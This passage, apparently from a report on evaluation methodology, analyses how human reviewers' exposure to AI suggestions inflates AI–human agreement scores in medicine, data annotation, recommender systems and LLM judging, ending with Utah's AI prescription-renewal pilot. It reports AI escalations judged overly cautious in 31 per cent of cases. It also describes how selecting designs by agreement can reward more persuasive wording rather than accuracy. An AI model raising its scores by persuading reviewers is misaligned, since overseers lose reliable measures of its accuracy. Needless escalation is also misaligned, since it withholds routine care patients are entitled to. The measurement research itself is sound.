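A second AI that is right only 60 per cent of the time has a blind agreement rate of 56 per cent with the same doctor, 12 points below the first AI's 68. With s = 0.5 for both, the scores rise to 78 and 84, so a 20-point difference in accuracy appears as a 6-point difference in agreement. Because the advice halves the gap in agreement from 12 points to 6, the hospital would need about four times as many cases to detect it, and might well conclude that the two AIs are equally good. The ratio of the two disagreement rates stays the same, at 44 to 32 without advice and 22 to 16 with it. If s can be assumed equal for both AIs, that ratio is a better comparison than the raw scores.

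The assumption could be realistic when people can't tell a good AI from a bad one. In the lie-detection experiment of *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants who weren't told the AI's quality switched to its guess on 22, 24 and 25 per cent of transcripts for a low-, middle- and high-quality AI, with no significant difference between the three. These are shares of all transcripts, so they are only a rough guide to s. When participants were told the quality, the figures were 14, 17 and 23 per cent, so they switched more often for the better AIs. This can widen the gap between the AIs' scores instead of narrowing it. If the doctor switched half the time for the 80 per cent AI but only a fifth of the time for the 60 per cent one, the scores would be 84 and 65, a wider gap than the blind one.

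If the weaker AI has the higher switch rate, the ranking can reverse. Suppose it writes fluent explanations, or its hospital is busier, and s is 0.8:

0.56 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.91

The AI that is right 60 per cent of the time now scores 91 per cent, more than the one that is right 80 per cent of the time. It takes the lead once its switch rate passes about 64 per cent. If the doctor switches as readily to the AI's wrong answers as to its right ones, the doctor's own accuracy falls from 80 to 64 per cent despite the AI's high score.

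This also gives a developer two ways to improve a score. To get the first AI from 84 to 88 per cent agreement with the switch rate s held at 50 per cent, the developer would have to raise its accuracy from 80 to about 93 per cent. Raising s from 50 to 62.5 per cent would have the same effect, and more persuasive wording might be enough to do it. A developer who tries several designs and keeps the one with the highest agreement will tend to select for both accuracy and a higher switch rate, even without intending to.

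### Why the score can't be unmixed

Given G₁ alone, nobody can work backwards to G₀. The formula has one known quantity and, even with r = 0, two unknown ones. Each of these combinations gives exactly 91 per cent:

| Blind agreement (G₀) | Switch rate (s) |
|---|---|
| 91% | 0 |
| 82% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 |
| 55% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 |

The doctors reach the AI's answer by themselves 91 times in 100 in the first row, but barely more than half the time in the fourth. Both rows have the same total agreement rate of 91%. More data of the same kind, even a million signed recommendations, would reduce the sampling error in that total but wouldn't show which row is true.

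Some bounds remain. If r is 0, blind agreement can't be higher than the observed score. A believable upper limit on the switch rate supplies a lower limit:

G₀ ≥ (G₁ − s_max) / (1 − s_max)

If the score is 91 per cent and we are confident that people switch to the AI's answer in at most half of disagreements, G₀ is at least 82 per cent. If they may switch in as many as two thirds, which is about how often physicians switched in the mental-health experiment when the AI recommended treatment, G₀ could be as low as 73 per cent.

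Audits from before the AI arrived can also help. If they show that a hospital's doctors were right 80 per cent of the time, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time on similar cases, then one or both are wrong in at most 40 per cent of cases. Blind agreement on a yes-or-no decision is therefore at least 60 per cent. An observed score of 84 would then put G₀ between 60 and 84 and s between 0 and 0.6, which is still a wide range.

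To settle this, the hospital needs decisions that doctors make without seeing the advice. It can withhold the advice in a random sample of cases, which measures G₀ directly. Or it can ask doctors to record an answer before they see the advice, which measures s and r but may change how they respond to the advice.

A third possibility is to pair the same people with different AIs. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, did this with data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and behaved nearly the same way with both models. The data were enough to estimate this weight well, but provided much less information about whether people noticed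 that the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. The method works only by assuming a particular model of how people combine evidence, so the second AI adds information but doesn't replace decisions made without advice.

### If the doctor and the AI share errors

The worked example assumed independent errors. That is often wrong, since the doctor and the AI look at the same scan and may have learned from the same textbooks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two judges are wrong together as

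p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For the doctor and the AI this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, and blind agreement becomes 68 + 32ρ per cent.

If ρ is 0.5, blind agreement is 84 per cent, the same score that independent errors and a switch rate of 0.5 produced. The doctor and the AI are both right in 72 cases and both wrong in 12, and each is right alone in 8, as in the right-hand column of the first table. Even a hospital that knew the correct answer in every case couldn't tell from these counts whether its doctors had followed the AI or had made the same mistakes on their own. Hiding the advice would lower the score to 68 if they had followed the AI and leave it at 84 if they hadn't.

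Some evidence suggests that ρ is small in practice. Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of image-recognition networks overlapped with people's barely more than chance predicts in two of their three main experiments, while people's errors overlapped clearly with each other's. Those networks are old now, but more recent work cited in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also finds that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than with machines'. However, an AI trained on doctors' past decisions could easily pick up their habits, which would raise ρ. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between pairs of language models judging the same claims. If the doctor and the AI had the same correlation, G₀ would be 76 per cent and a switch rate of only one third would explain a score of 84. Assuming independence therefore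 tends to exaggerate the AI's influence.

### If there are more than two answers

On a yes-or-no question, two people who are both wrong always agree. With four possible diagnoses, they may be wrong in different ways. If wrong answers are chosen at random, they match a third of the time, and blind agreement in the example drops from 68 to 65.3 per cent. They probably match more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two language models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, blind agreement in the example would be 66.4 per cent. The difference is small because the doctor and the AI are seldom wrong together, and it would matter more on harder questions.

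With more than two possible answers, a doctor can also switch from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis, which couldn't happen in the yes-or-no example. This raises the agreement rate without helping the patient. A doctor might also switch to a third diagnosis that the AI never mentioned, so counting every change of mind overstates s.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people, not selected for medical training, chose among three diagnoses for a described patient, heard a recommendation in a synthetic voice, and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of trials when the recommendation contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it confirmed their choice, so s is at most 0.457 and r is 0.012. The researchers had scripted the "AI" to agree with each participant's first choice in half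 of the trials, so G₀ was 50 per cent and final agreement could have reached 72 per cent. The recommendations depended only on participants' first answers, not on any diagnosis by the AI, and the researchers didn't count any of the options as correct.

A switch is hard to define when the advice comes from a chatbot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people question a language model over several turns and may accept one part of its answer while rejecting another, so there may be no single moment before the advice and no single answer to match. The formula still holds if an evaluator can define a match and say what the person would have decided alone, but both take more judgement than with a yes-or-no alert.

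### If people resist the advice

So far r has been zero or close to it. When it isn't, advice can lower the score. This happens whenever

G₀r > (1 − G₀)s

In the worked example, an r of a little under half of s cancels the effect of s on the agreement rate. If 10 per cent of would-be disagreers switch to the AI's answer and 10 per cent of would-be agreers move away from it, agreement falls from 68 to 64 per cent. The higher the blind agreement, the smaller the r needed to cancel a given s, because there are more matches to lose. For the two observers who agree on 90.5 per cent of cases, an r of just over 5 per cent cancels a switch rate of 50 per cent. A low score after advice can therefore come from a good AI whose users distrust it, and it no longer follows that G₀ is below G₁. A score of 91 per cent would also fit perfect blind agreement with an r of 9 per cent.

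This kind of movement is easy to miss, as *Beyond AI advice* again shows. Its adoption rates imply that advice raised agreement by about 10 points, but its comparison of people with and without advice implies a smaller rise. With advice, people were about 5.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. If every decision has two options, both changes are moves of roughly 5.5 points towards the AI. One likely reason for the difference is that, in the studies that compared separate groups, the researchers set the adoption rate to zero wherever people had moved away from the advice. An r of around 6 per cent would close the gap, although the two sets of figures also average over cases in different ways.

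Even a randomised trial measures only the net effect of the two movements, towards the advice and away from it. The Wisconsin judge's rise of 5.6 points fits a switch rate of 19 per cent with no resistance, and it fits a switch rate of 30 per cent with an r of 5 per cent almost as well. The algorithm would have changed about 6 in every 100 decisions under the first pair of rates and 12 or 13 under the second. This uncertainty doesn't affect the blind agreement rate, which is measured from the cases without advice.

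## Do an AI's scores rise when its suggestions shaped the labels?

If suggestions pull people towards an AI's answers, the AI should score higher against labels from people who saw its suggestions than against labels from people who didn't. Researchers test this by asking two groups to label the same material, showing the AI's suggestions to only one group, and scoring the AI against each group's labels.

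This question matters most in data annotation, where people label the examples that developers use to test their systems. Labelling is slow and expensive, so many teams have a language model propose the labels and pay people to review them, a practice called *pre-annotation*. If a team then tests the same model on the reviewed labels, it is scoring the model partly against the model's own suggestions.

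### The same excerpts with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran this test with 410 online workers, who made over 7,000 annotations. They preregistered their hypotheses. The main set was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination decisions. Workers ticked whichever of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A second set of 200 excerpts, with 41 labels, came from conversations about life in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election.

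Five workers labelled each excerpt in each version of the experiment, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. For the New York excerpts, a control group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a plain list, one as a list with a note that it came from an AI, and one as highlighted boxes on the form. A fifth group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model. For the Boston excerpts, one group worked without suggestions and another saw GPT-4's plain list.

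| New York excerpts | Workers saw no suggestions | Workers saw the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 workers chose** | 40% | 81–87% |
| **GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 workers chose** | 24% | 56–65% |
| **GPT-4's labels that all 5 workers chose** | 8% | 28–38% |
| **GPT-4's average F1 score** | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| **Llama's average F1 score** | 0.44 | 0.79 |

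The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, with *recall*, the share of the answer key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and it rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the workers' labels had changed. Each model had labelled every excerpt just once, before the workers saw anything, so its answers were the same in both comparisons. A rise that large would normally suggest a much better model.

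The paper gives overlap figures and F1 scores for New York only, so the size of the effect is estimated from one set of labels. For Boston, it reports how long people took and how they rated their own understanding. Suggestions didn't save time in either city. Workers in New York averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 with them, while workers in Boston averaged 72 without and 84 with them. The groups with suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time. In both cities, workers with suggestions felt they understood the community's concerns better.

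The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers. Without them, the label "Basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts and was the least common of three personal motives for health decisions. With GPT-4's suggestions on the screen, it applied to 19, as many as "Getting back to normal".

Comparisons between the two models also became unreliable. The next table gives F1 scores for three of the 20 labels. In the last two columns, each model is scored against labels from workers who saw that model's suggestions.

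| Label | GPT-4, no suggestions | Llama, no suggestions | GPT-4, own suggestions | Llama, own suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health Education & Support** | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| **Mistrust or Skepticism** | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Discussion of post-pandemic future** | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Llama was ahead of GPT-4 on the first label when workers saw no suggestions, but behind when they did. On the second label, a 15-point gap between the models disappeared, and on the third, GPT-4 lost a clear lead. Each label applied to fewer than 20 excerpts in the control group, so chance probably explains part of these changes. Still, a team with only the reviewed labels would have chosen a different model on two of the three labels and seen no difference on the other.

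### Why subjective labels are most exposed

When a speaker in one of these conversations describes a church that helped her find childcare, several labels could reasonably apply. Workers who labelled the same excerpts independently showed only low to medium agreement, depending on the label. A worker who isn't sure whether a label fits has little reason to reject a plausible suggestion, and can't check it the way they could check a number copied from a table.

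The lack of a clear answer also makes the damage hard to find afterwards. An auditor can catch a misread number by checking it against the original document, but an auditor's view that "Health Education & Support" doesn't fit an excerpt is just another opinion.

Projects usually deal with subjective labels by asking several people and taking a majority vote. This works well when people make mistakes independently, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. But if everyone sees the same suggestion, it shifts them all in the same direction, and the vote can amplify the shift. Suppose each worker has a 45 per cent chance of choosing a certain label unaided. At least three of five will then choose it about 41 per cent of the time. If a suggestion raises each worker's chance to 70 per cent, at least three will choose it about 84 per cent of the time. The vote has turned a 25-point shift in each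 worker's chance into a 43-point shift in the answer key. These majority-vote figures are close to what Schroeder and colleagues observed, although real labels vary in how obvious they are.

High agreement among the workers doesn't show that the labels are good either, because a shared suggestion raises agreement even when the suggestion is wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that some earlier studies used such agreement to judge pre-annotated data to be good. They also cite research in which mistakes were more systematic after pre-annotation than when people worked unaided. Adding workers reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones.

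Schroeder and colleagues used general crowd workers and a deliberately ambiguous task, and they note that specialists might resist the suggestions more. Their result is probably near the upper end of what to expect from a careful annotation project.

### Mistakes that survive review

A task with a definite answer offers some protection, but how much depends on what a reviewer has to know to spot the mistake. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. ("Scope 3" covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The AI was simulated, and experts had already established the right answers.

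All participants saw the same ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, in which four of the suggestions were wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, for example by swapping two digits, and about 77 per cent of those in which it had taken a number from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required applying the rules about which figures count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

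So participants removed most of the slips that anyone could see but left most of the conceptual errors. An answer key built from their decisions would be mostly accurate on the easy points, but on the hard ones it would count many of the AI's mistakes as correct. It would also count some correct advice as wrong. Only 21 per cent of participants accepted one correct suggestion, which they needed to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise as correct.

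Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task at random:

- **Extra work:** half of the participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion.
- **First impressions:** the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay:** half were told that the most accurate 10 per cent would earn a bonus.

The first three suggestions and the bonus made no meaningful difference, but the extra work did. People who had to supply a number rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was about the same, at 68 per cent against 66 for the others. Adding a box to a form can therefore raise an AI's acceptance rate without changing the AI or making its reviewers much more accurate.

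The choice of reviewers matters too. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of its errors. Beck and colleagues point out that this could be a problem when AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, evaluate AI systems themselves.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the missed errors people would have made unaided.

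### Film ratings

Designers of recommender systems faced this problem two decades before language models began labelling data. A film site predicts how many stars a user will give a film, and developers measure its accuracy by comparing the predictions with the ratings users later enter. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues had users rate films again while looking at predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had altered. The new ratings tended to move towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. People who saw no prediction gave much the same rating the second time, according to the slides of a later talk, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems*, so simple inconsistency doesn't explain the shift.

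Suppose a user's real opinion of a film is 3 stars, the site shows a prediction of 4.5, and the user moves a third of the way towards it and enters 3.5. The site's real error was 1.5 stars, but the stored data show an error of 1. If w is the weight of advice, every measured error shrinks in the same way:

measured error = (1 − w) × real error

The shrinkage favours whichever recommender was running when users entered their ratings. A rival system that predicts 2.5 stars for the same film is half a star from the user's opinion but a full star from the stored 3.5. The two systems therefore appear equally accurate, although the original recommender's real error was three times as large.

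A designer who knows w, and has kept a record of the predictions, can try to reverse the shift:

opinion = (rating − w × prediction) / (1 − w)

In the example this gives (3.5 − 1.5) / (2/3), which is 3 stars again. To estimate w, the site could randomly raise some predictions by a star, lower others, and measure how far the ratings follow. But w varies from person to person. If a user ignored the prediction and entered 3, applying the average w of one third would wrongly lower the rating to 2.25. Dividing by 1 − w also magnifies any random variation in the ratings. It is simpler to hide the prediction until the user has rated the film. Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, which may limit deliberate manipulation, but a site whose predictions are wrong by accident would probably arouse less suspicion.

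Hiding the number doesn't remove all of the recommender's influence, because the site also affects which films people watch and rate. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) raises this concern about MovieLens, a widely used collection of ratings gathered over more than two decades by a film recommendation site. Even if every rating is honest, the collection may contain mostly films that the site's algorithms showed people.

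### When GPT-4 judged the judges

Developers now often use one language model to judge the answers of others by having it pick the better of two answers to a question. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential early test of whether people would make the same choices, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on a set of 80 questions called MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85 per cent of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent.

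During data collection, anyone whose vote differed from GPT-4's saw GPT-4's reasoning, with a notice that it disagreed with their vote. They could call the reasoning wrong, or call it reasonable and either keep or change their vote. People found the reasoning reasonable in 75 per cent of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people to judge better. It may, but the paper also includes a wrong judgement that a tired student could easily have called reasonable. GPT-4 had to decide which of two answers gave the right number of integers satisfying an inequality. It worked through the cases neatly but copied an arithmetic slip from one of the answers and arrived at 20. The right number is 19, which GPT-4 had found when it answered the question by itself.

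People voted before they saw GPT-4's verdict on a question, but the paper doesn't say whether its agreement figures, including the 85 per cent, use these original votes or the changed ones. If they use the original votes, 85 per cent is a blind figure, and counting the changes would have raised it to about 90. If they include the changes, the earlier formula gives blind agreement of about 77 per cent, which is below the 81 per cent between humans. That estimate is rough, since some people may have changed to a tie and the changes would have affected agreement between humans too. GPT-4 could also have slightly influenced the original votes, because people judged at least 20 questions each and might have learned its standards along the way.

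The paper's other agreement figures, from Chatbot Arena, make the first reading more plausible. Visitors to this public website compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. They saw no verdict from GPT-4, yet it agreed with 87 per cent of their votes when ties were left out (64 per cent with ties). The people and questions were different, but such high agreement without visible verdicts suggests that showing the verdicts didn't create most of the 85 per cent agreement.

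The same procedure could raise scores more in specialist fields, where people disagree with the model more often. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that experts agreed with a language model's overall preferences 60 per cent of the time in mental health and 64 per cent in dietetics, but agreed with each other 72 and 75 per cent of the time. If those experts had seen the model's verdict after each disagreement, and had changed their minds as often as Zheng's students, their agreement with the model would have risen to 74 and 76 per cent, and the model would have seemed as good a judge as one of the experts.

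### Correction or drift?

Defenders of pre-annotation can reply that unaided labels are often careless and that suggestions help people notice what they missed. If so, the higher score may be more accurate. Suppose an AI labels 90 per cent of yes-or-no items correctly, hurried workers label 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. Without suggestions, the workers and the AI agree on only 74 per cent of items, well below the AI's real accuracy. If workers accept every suggestion that corrects a mistake of theirs and no others, agreement rises to 92 per cent, close to the AI's real accuracy. If they accept all suggestions, agreement rises to 100 per cent.

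Schroeder and colleagues' results don't settle whether the labels improved or merely moved closer to the AI's. When they scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, the average F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against the unaided workers. Both models may have detected things that the workers overlooked, or they may apply the labels in a similar way that differs from people's. Workers failed 11.6 per cent of the simple questions that tested whether they understood the task, with no significant difference between the groups, so the suggestions didn't make them noticeably more careful or more careless. But these questions used excerpts on which nearly everyone agrees, so they would not have detected subtler changes.

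The most direct evidence would come from a trusted set of labels that the AI had no part in. Researchers could then count how many of the changed labels moved closer to the trusted ones and how many moved further away. Schroeder and colleagues had no trusted labels, though they did have an unaided group. Beck and colleagues had expert answers but no unaided group. Trusted labels may already exist for the New York conversations, because the community workers who wrote the list of labels also used it to label quotes.

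Planting wrong suggestions, as in the film experiment, is another test. People who use suggestions to correct themselves should accept right ones far more often than wrong ones. A project could also ask some workers to recheck their own labels without suggestions. If that fixes most of the careless mistakes, the project can have the correction without the AI's influence.

When labels are too subjective for experts to settle, researchers could compare people who saw different AIs' suggestions for the same excerpts. Where GPT-4 and Llama disagree, both groups of workers should arrive at the same label if the suggestions correct their mistakes, but each group should end up closer to the model it saw if workers drift toward the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment already includes a group for each model.

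## Does a second opinion on the disagreements correct the score?

An agreement score counts every disagreement against the AI, even when the AI was right. One remedy is to ask another expert to review the disagreements, and to credit the AI whenever that expert agrees with it. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this *discrepant analysis*. Companies and regulators now do much the same with AI, but the practice has a flaw, which is worse when people saw the AI's advice before deciding.

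Discrepant analysis became common in the 1990s, when researchers were evaluating DNA-based tests for chlamydia. Their reference standard was culture (growing the bacterium from a patient's sample), which misses many infections. When the DNA test was positive and the culture was negative, they ran a further test and reclassified the patient as infected if that was positive too. They didn't retest samples where the DNA test and the culture agreed. Alula Hadgu (1996) objected in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that this makes a new test look better than it is. The further test was often DNA-based as well, so it could repeat the first DNA test's mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises test makers not to report results revised this way.

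### Why the score can only rise

Let A be the original agreement rate and t the share of the rechecked disagreements in which the reviewer sides with the AI. Then

revised agreement = A + (1 − A) × t

Since t can't be negative, the revised score is never lower than the original. A reviewer could lower it only by finding a mistake in a case where the AI and the first person agreed, and the reviewer never sees those cases. The formula is the same as the one for the effect of advice, with t in place of the switch rate.

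In the earlier worked example, a doctor and an AI are each right in 80 cases out of 100, and they agree in 68. Suppose a specialist who is never wrong rechecks the other 32 and sides with the AI in 16 of them. The revised score is 84, which is closer than 68 to the AI's real accuracy of 80 but still 4 points too high. The extra points come from the four cases in which the doctor and the AI made the same mistake. Tossing a coin for each of the 32 cases would also give a score of 84 on average, so the increase doesn't depend on the specialist's skill.

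If the doctor sees the advice first and switches in half of the disagreements, the recheck does more harm than good:

| Out of 100 cases | Doctor decided without the advice | Doctor saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement before the recheck** | 68 | 84 |
| **Disagreements in which the specialist sides with the AI** | 16 | 8 |
| **Agreement after the recheck** | 84 | 92 |
| **AI's real accuracy** | 80 | 80 |

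With a perfect specialist, the revised score equals the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases in which the AI and the doctor were both wrong. The advice has raised that share from 4 to 12 per cent. In eight cases, the doctor switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. If the doctor hadn't switched, the specialist would have reviewed those cases and ruled against the AI. Instead, they count as agreements and nobody reviews them.

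### Watson for Oncology

Rechecking disagreements can raise the agreement score considerably. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, with a panel of cancer specialists at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancer cases. The panel had chosen treatments between 2014 and 2016, and the researchers ran Watson on the same cases in 2016. Watson's recommendations matched the panel's in 73 per cent of cases. After the panel reconsidered the cases that didn't match, agreement rose to 93 per cent, which became the study's headline result.

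The panel made its original decisions without Watson, so 73 per cent is a blind agreement rate. The researchers also hid Watson's answers during the second review. That review was justified because new drugs and guidelines had appeared since 2014, and it would be unfair to mark Watson down for recommending a treatment that the panel couldn't have chosen at the time.

But new guidelines could also have changed the panel's mind about cases where it had agreed with Watson, and it didn't reconsider those. If it had, and had moved away from Watson's advice in one in ten of them, final agreement would have been about 86 per cent. Hiding Watson's answers doesn't solve this, because the bias comes from reviewing only the disagreements. Specialists who know why a case has come back to them can also tell that Watson disagreed with their first answer.

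The researchers also defined a match generously. Watson sorted treatments into those it recommended, those it offered "for consideration" and those it advised against, and the researchers counted a match if the panel's choice was in either of the first two groups.

### How Utah is testing AI prescription renewals

A pilot that began in Utah in January 2026 raises the same problem for a decision about how much independence to give an AI. Doctronic, a New York start-up, has built a system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't normally let an AI do this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

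A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database that includes records of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers raise no concern, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

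The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It sets out three phases:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal decision afterwards.
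- **Phase three:** physicians review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals.

The agreement lists "physician concordance rate" as a benchmark for phase one, together with the AI's approval rate and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without technical trouble. It sets no passing rate for any of them. The state must therefore decide whether the concordance rate is high enough after seeing it, which makes it easier to settle for whatever the pilot produces. The agreement does require Doctronic to report separate rates for approvals and denials each month, which is more informative than a single total.

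In phase one, the physician reviews a renewal that the AI has already recommended, so the concordance rate measures agreement after advice. Utah could have run the AI silently at first, with physicians deciding before they saw its recommendation.

### Doctronic's study of 500 visits

According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), Doctronic supported its application with a study that its founders and other researchers carried out on 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of visits, and the two treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2 per cent.

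The company doesn't state in its summary whether the clinicians had seen the AI's output when they made their decisions. They could have, since Doctronic's ordinary service lets patients talk to the AI and then book a visit with a physician. If they had, the 99.2 per cent is a rate of agreement after advice, not a blind one. Until Doctronic settles this point, the figure shouldn't be treated as evidence that the AI and the clinicians reached the same plans independently.

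Even an agreement rate from clinicians who hadn't seen the AI's advice would need careful interpretation. The AI's plans matched the clinicians' far more often than its diagnoses did, which suggests that different diagnoses often led to similar treatment, or that the researchers defined "aligned" loosely. A clinician may recommend rest, fluids and painkillers for several viral infections, and an AI can match that advice without identifying the right one. Urgent care also differs from renewing a long-term prescription, where the main question is often whether something has changed since the last visit.

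Experts in the study also gave a second opinion on the visits in which the diagnoses differed, and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1 per cent of them. This is useful evidence about the disagreements, but it doesn't show how often the AI and the clinician agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

### From 91 to 97 per cent

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and the reviewing physician agreed in 91 per cent of those. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases. Physicians considered 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

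| Out of 100 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal (72)** | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| **AI escalated the case (28)** | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| **Total** | 84.8 | 15.2 |

Overall agreement at first review was therefore about 85 per cent, lower than the 91 per cent for renewals alone. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, physicians favoured renewal in about 74 of every 100 requests. A system that always recommended renewal would have matched those decisions about 74 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.61.

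Physicians agreed with recommendations to renew more often than with escalations. The AI may be too cautious, as the state believes, but some of Utah's reviewers may also have been readier to approve a renewal because the AI had proposed it. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, physicians were much more willing to follow an AI that recommended treatment than one that advised against it. By the earlier bounds, blind agreement could be only 73 per cent when the score is 91 per cent, if reviewers switched in two thirds of disagreements. The published results don't show how often they switched.

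A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases, so the second physician approved the renewal in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. This method, called discrepant analysis, could raise the score but not lower it.

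Fierce Healthcare adds that the result reflects the expected disagreement between reviewers. It's true that one cautious physician's objection doesn't prove that the AI was wrong about the 9 per cent. But if physicians often differ, a second one would also have objected to some of the renewals in the 91 per cent that the first approved.

| What counts as confirming a recommended renewal | Share confirmed |
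|---|---|
| **The first physician approves** | 91% |
| **Either physician approves** | 97% |
| **Both approve, if independent second physicians reject 9% of the approved renewals** | about 83% |

The last row is hypothetical, and it may be a little harsh because the approved renewals were probably the easier ones. We could instead assume that the second physicians are exactly as strict as the first and would reject 9 renewals in every 100. They rejected 3 of the disputed ones, so they would reject 6 of those that the first physicians approved, and both physicians would approve 85 per cent. Under either assumption, a rule that lets either physician approve gives a figure more than ten points higher than a rule that requires both.

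A second opinion was also a weak way to resolve many of these disputes. If the first physician wants a kidney test before renewing a drug, the test result can show whether the caution was justified, while a colleague's view that the test is unnecessary is only another opinion.

### Do physicians agree with each other any more often?

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations "as often as they agree with each other". Researchers often use human-to-human agreement as a benchmark when they have no answer key, as Zheng and colleagues did when they tested GPT-4 as a judge. This is sensible because if two competent physicians agree on only 85 per cent of cases, nobody should expect an AI to agree with either of them on 99 per cent.

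The published results aren't enough to check the claim. Second physicians looked only at renewals that the first had declined to approve, and they sided with the first physician in about a third of them. A third is too low an estimate of how often physicians agree, because these were the disputed cases. The overall figure depends on what second physicians would have done with the other 91 per cent. If they had approved every one, physicians would have agreed with each other on 94 per cent of the recommended renewals. If they had rejected 9 per cent of that group, the figure would have been about 86 per cent. Physicians' agreement with the AI, at 91 per cent, lies between the two.

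A more basic problem is that both physicians were reviewing the AI's recommendation. An extreme example shows why this matters. Suppose two doctors are each right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently, while the "AI" tosses a coin. Without seeing its answers, the doctors agree with each other on 68 per cent of cases and with the coin on 50 per cent. Now both doctors see the coin's answer first, and each switches to it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed:

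| | Doctors agree with each other | Each doctor agrees with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody sees the coin's answer** | 68% | 50% |
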